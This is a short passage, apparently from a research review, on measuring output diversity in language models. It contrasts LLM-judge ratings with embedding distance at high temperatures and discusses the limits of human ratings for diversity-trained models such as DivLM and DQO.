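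Diversity scores can also depend on quality. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini rated the content of responses as less diverse at the highest temperatures, perhaps because nonsensical responses seem alike. Embedding distance kept rising with temperature, so it would have counted the same nonsense as extra diversity.

Human ratings would help, but they are rare for models trained for variety. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people judged which of two sets was more varied, not which was better. In the ratings that Solati Dehkordi and Lampos collected, people scored DivLM and DQO almost equally for quality and DivLM much higher for variety. This is a matched-quality comparison, but both are designs for variety, and the raters didn't score the original chat model at any temperature.
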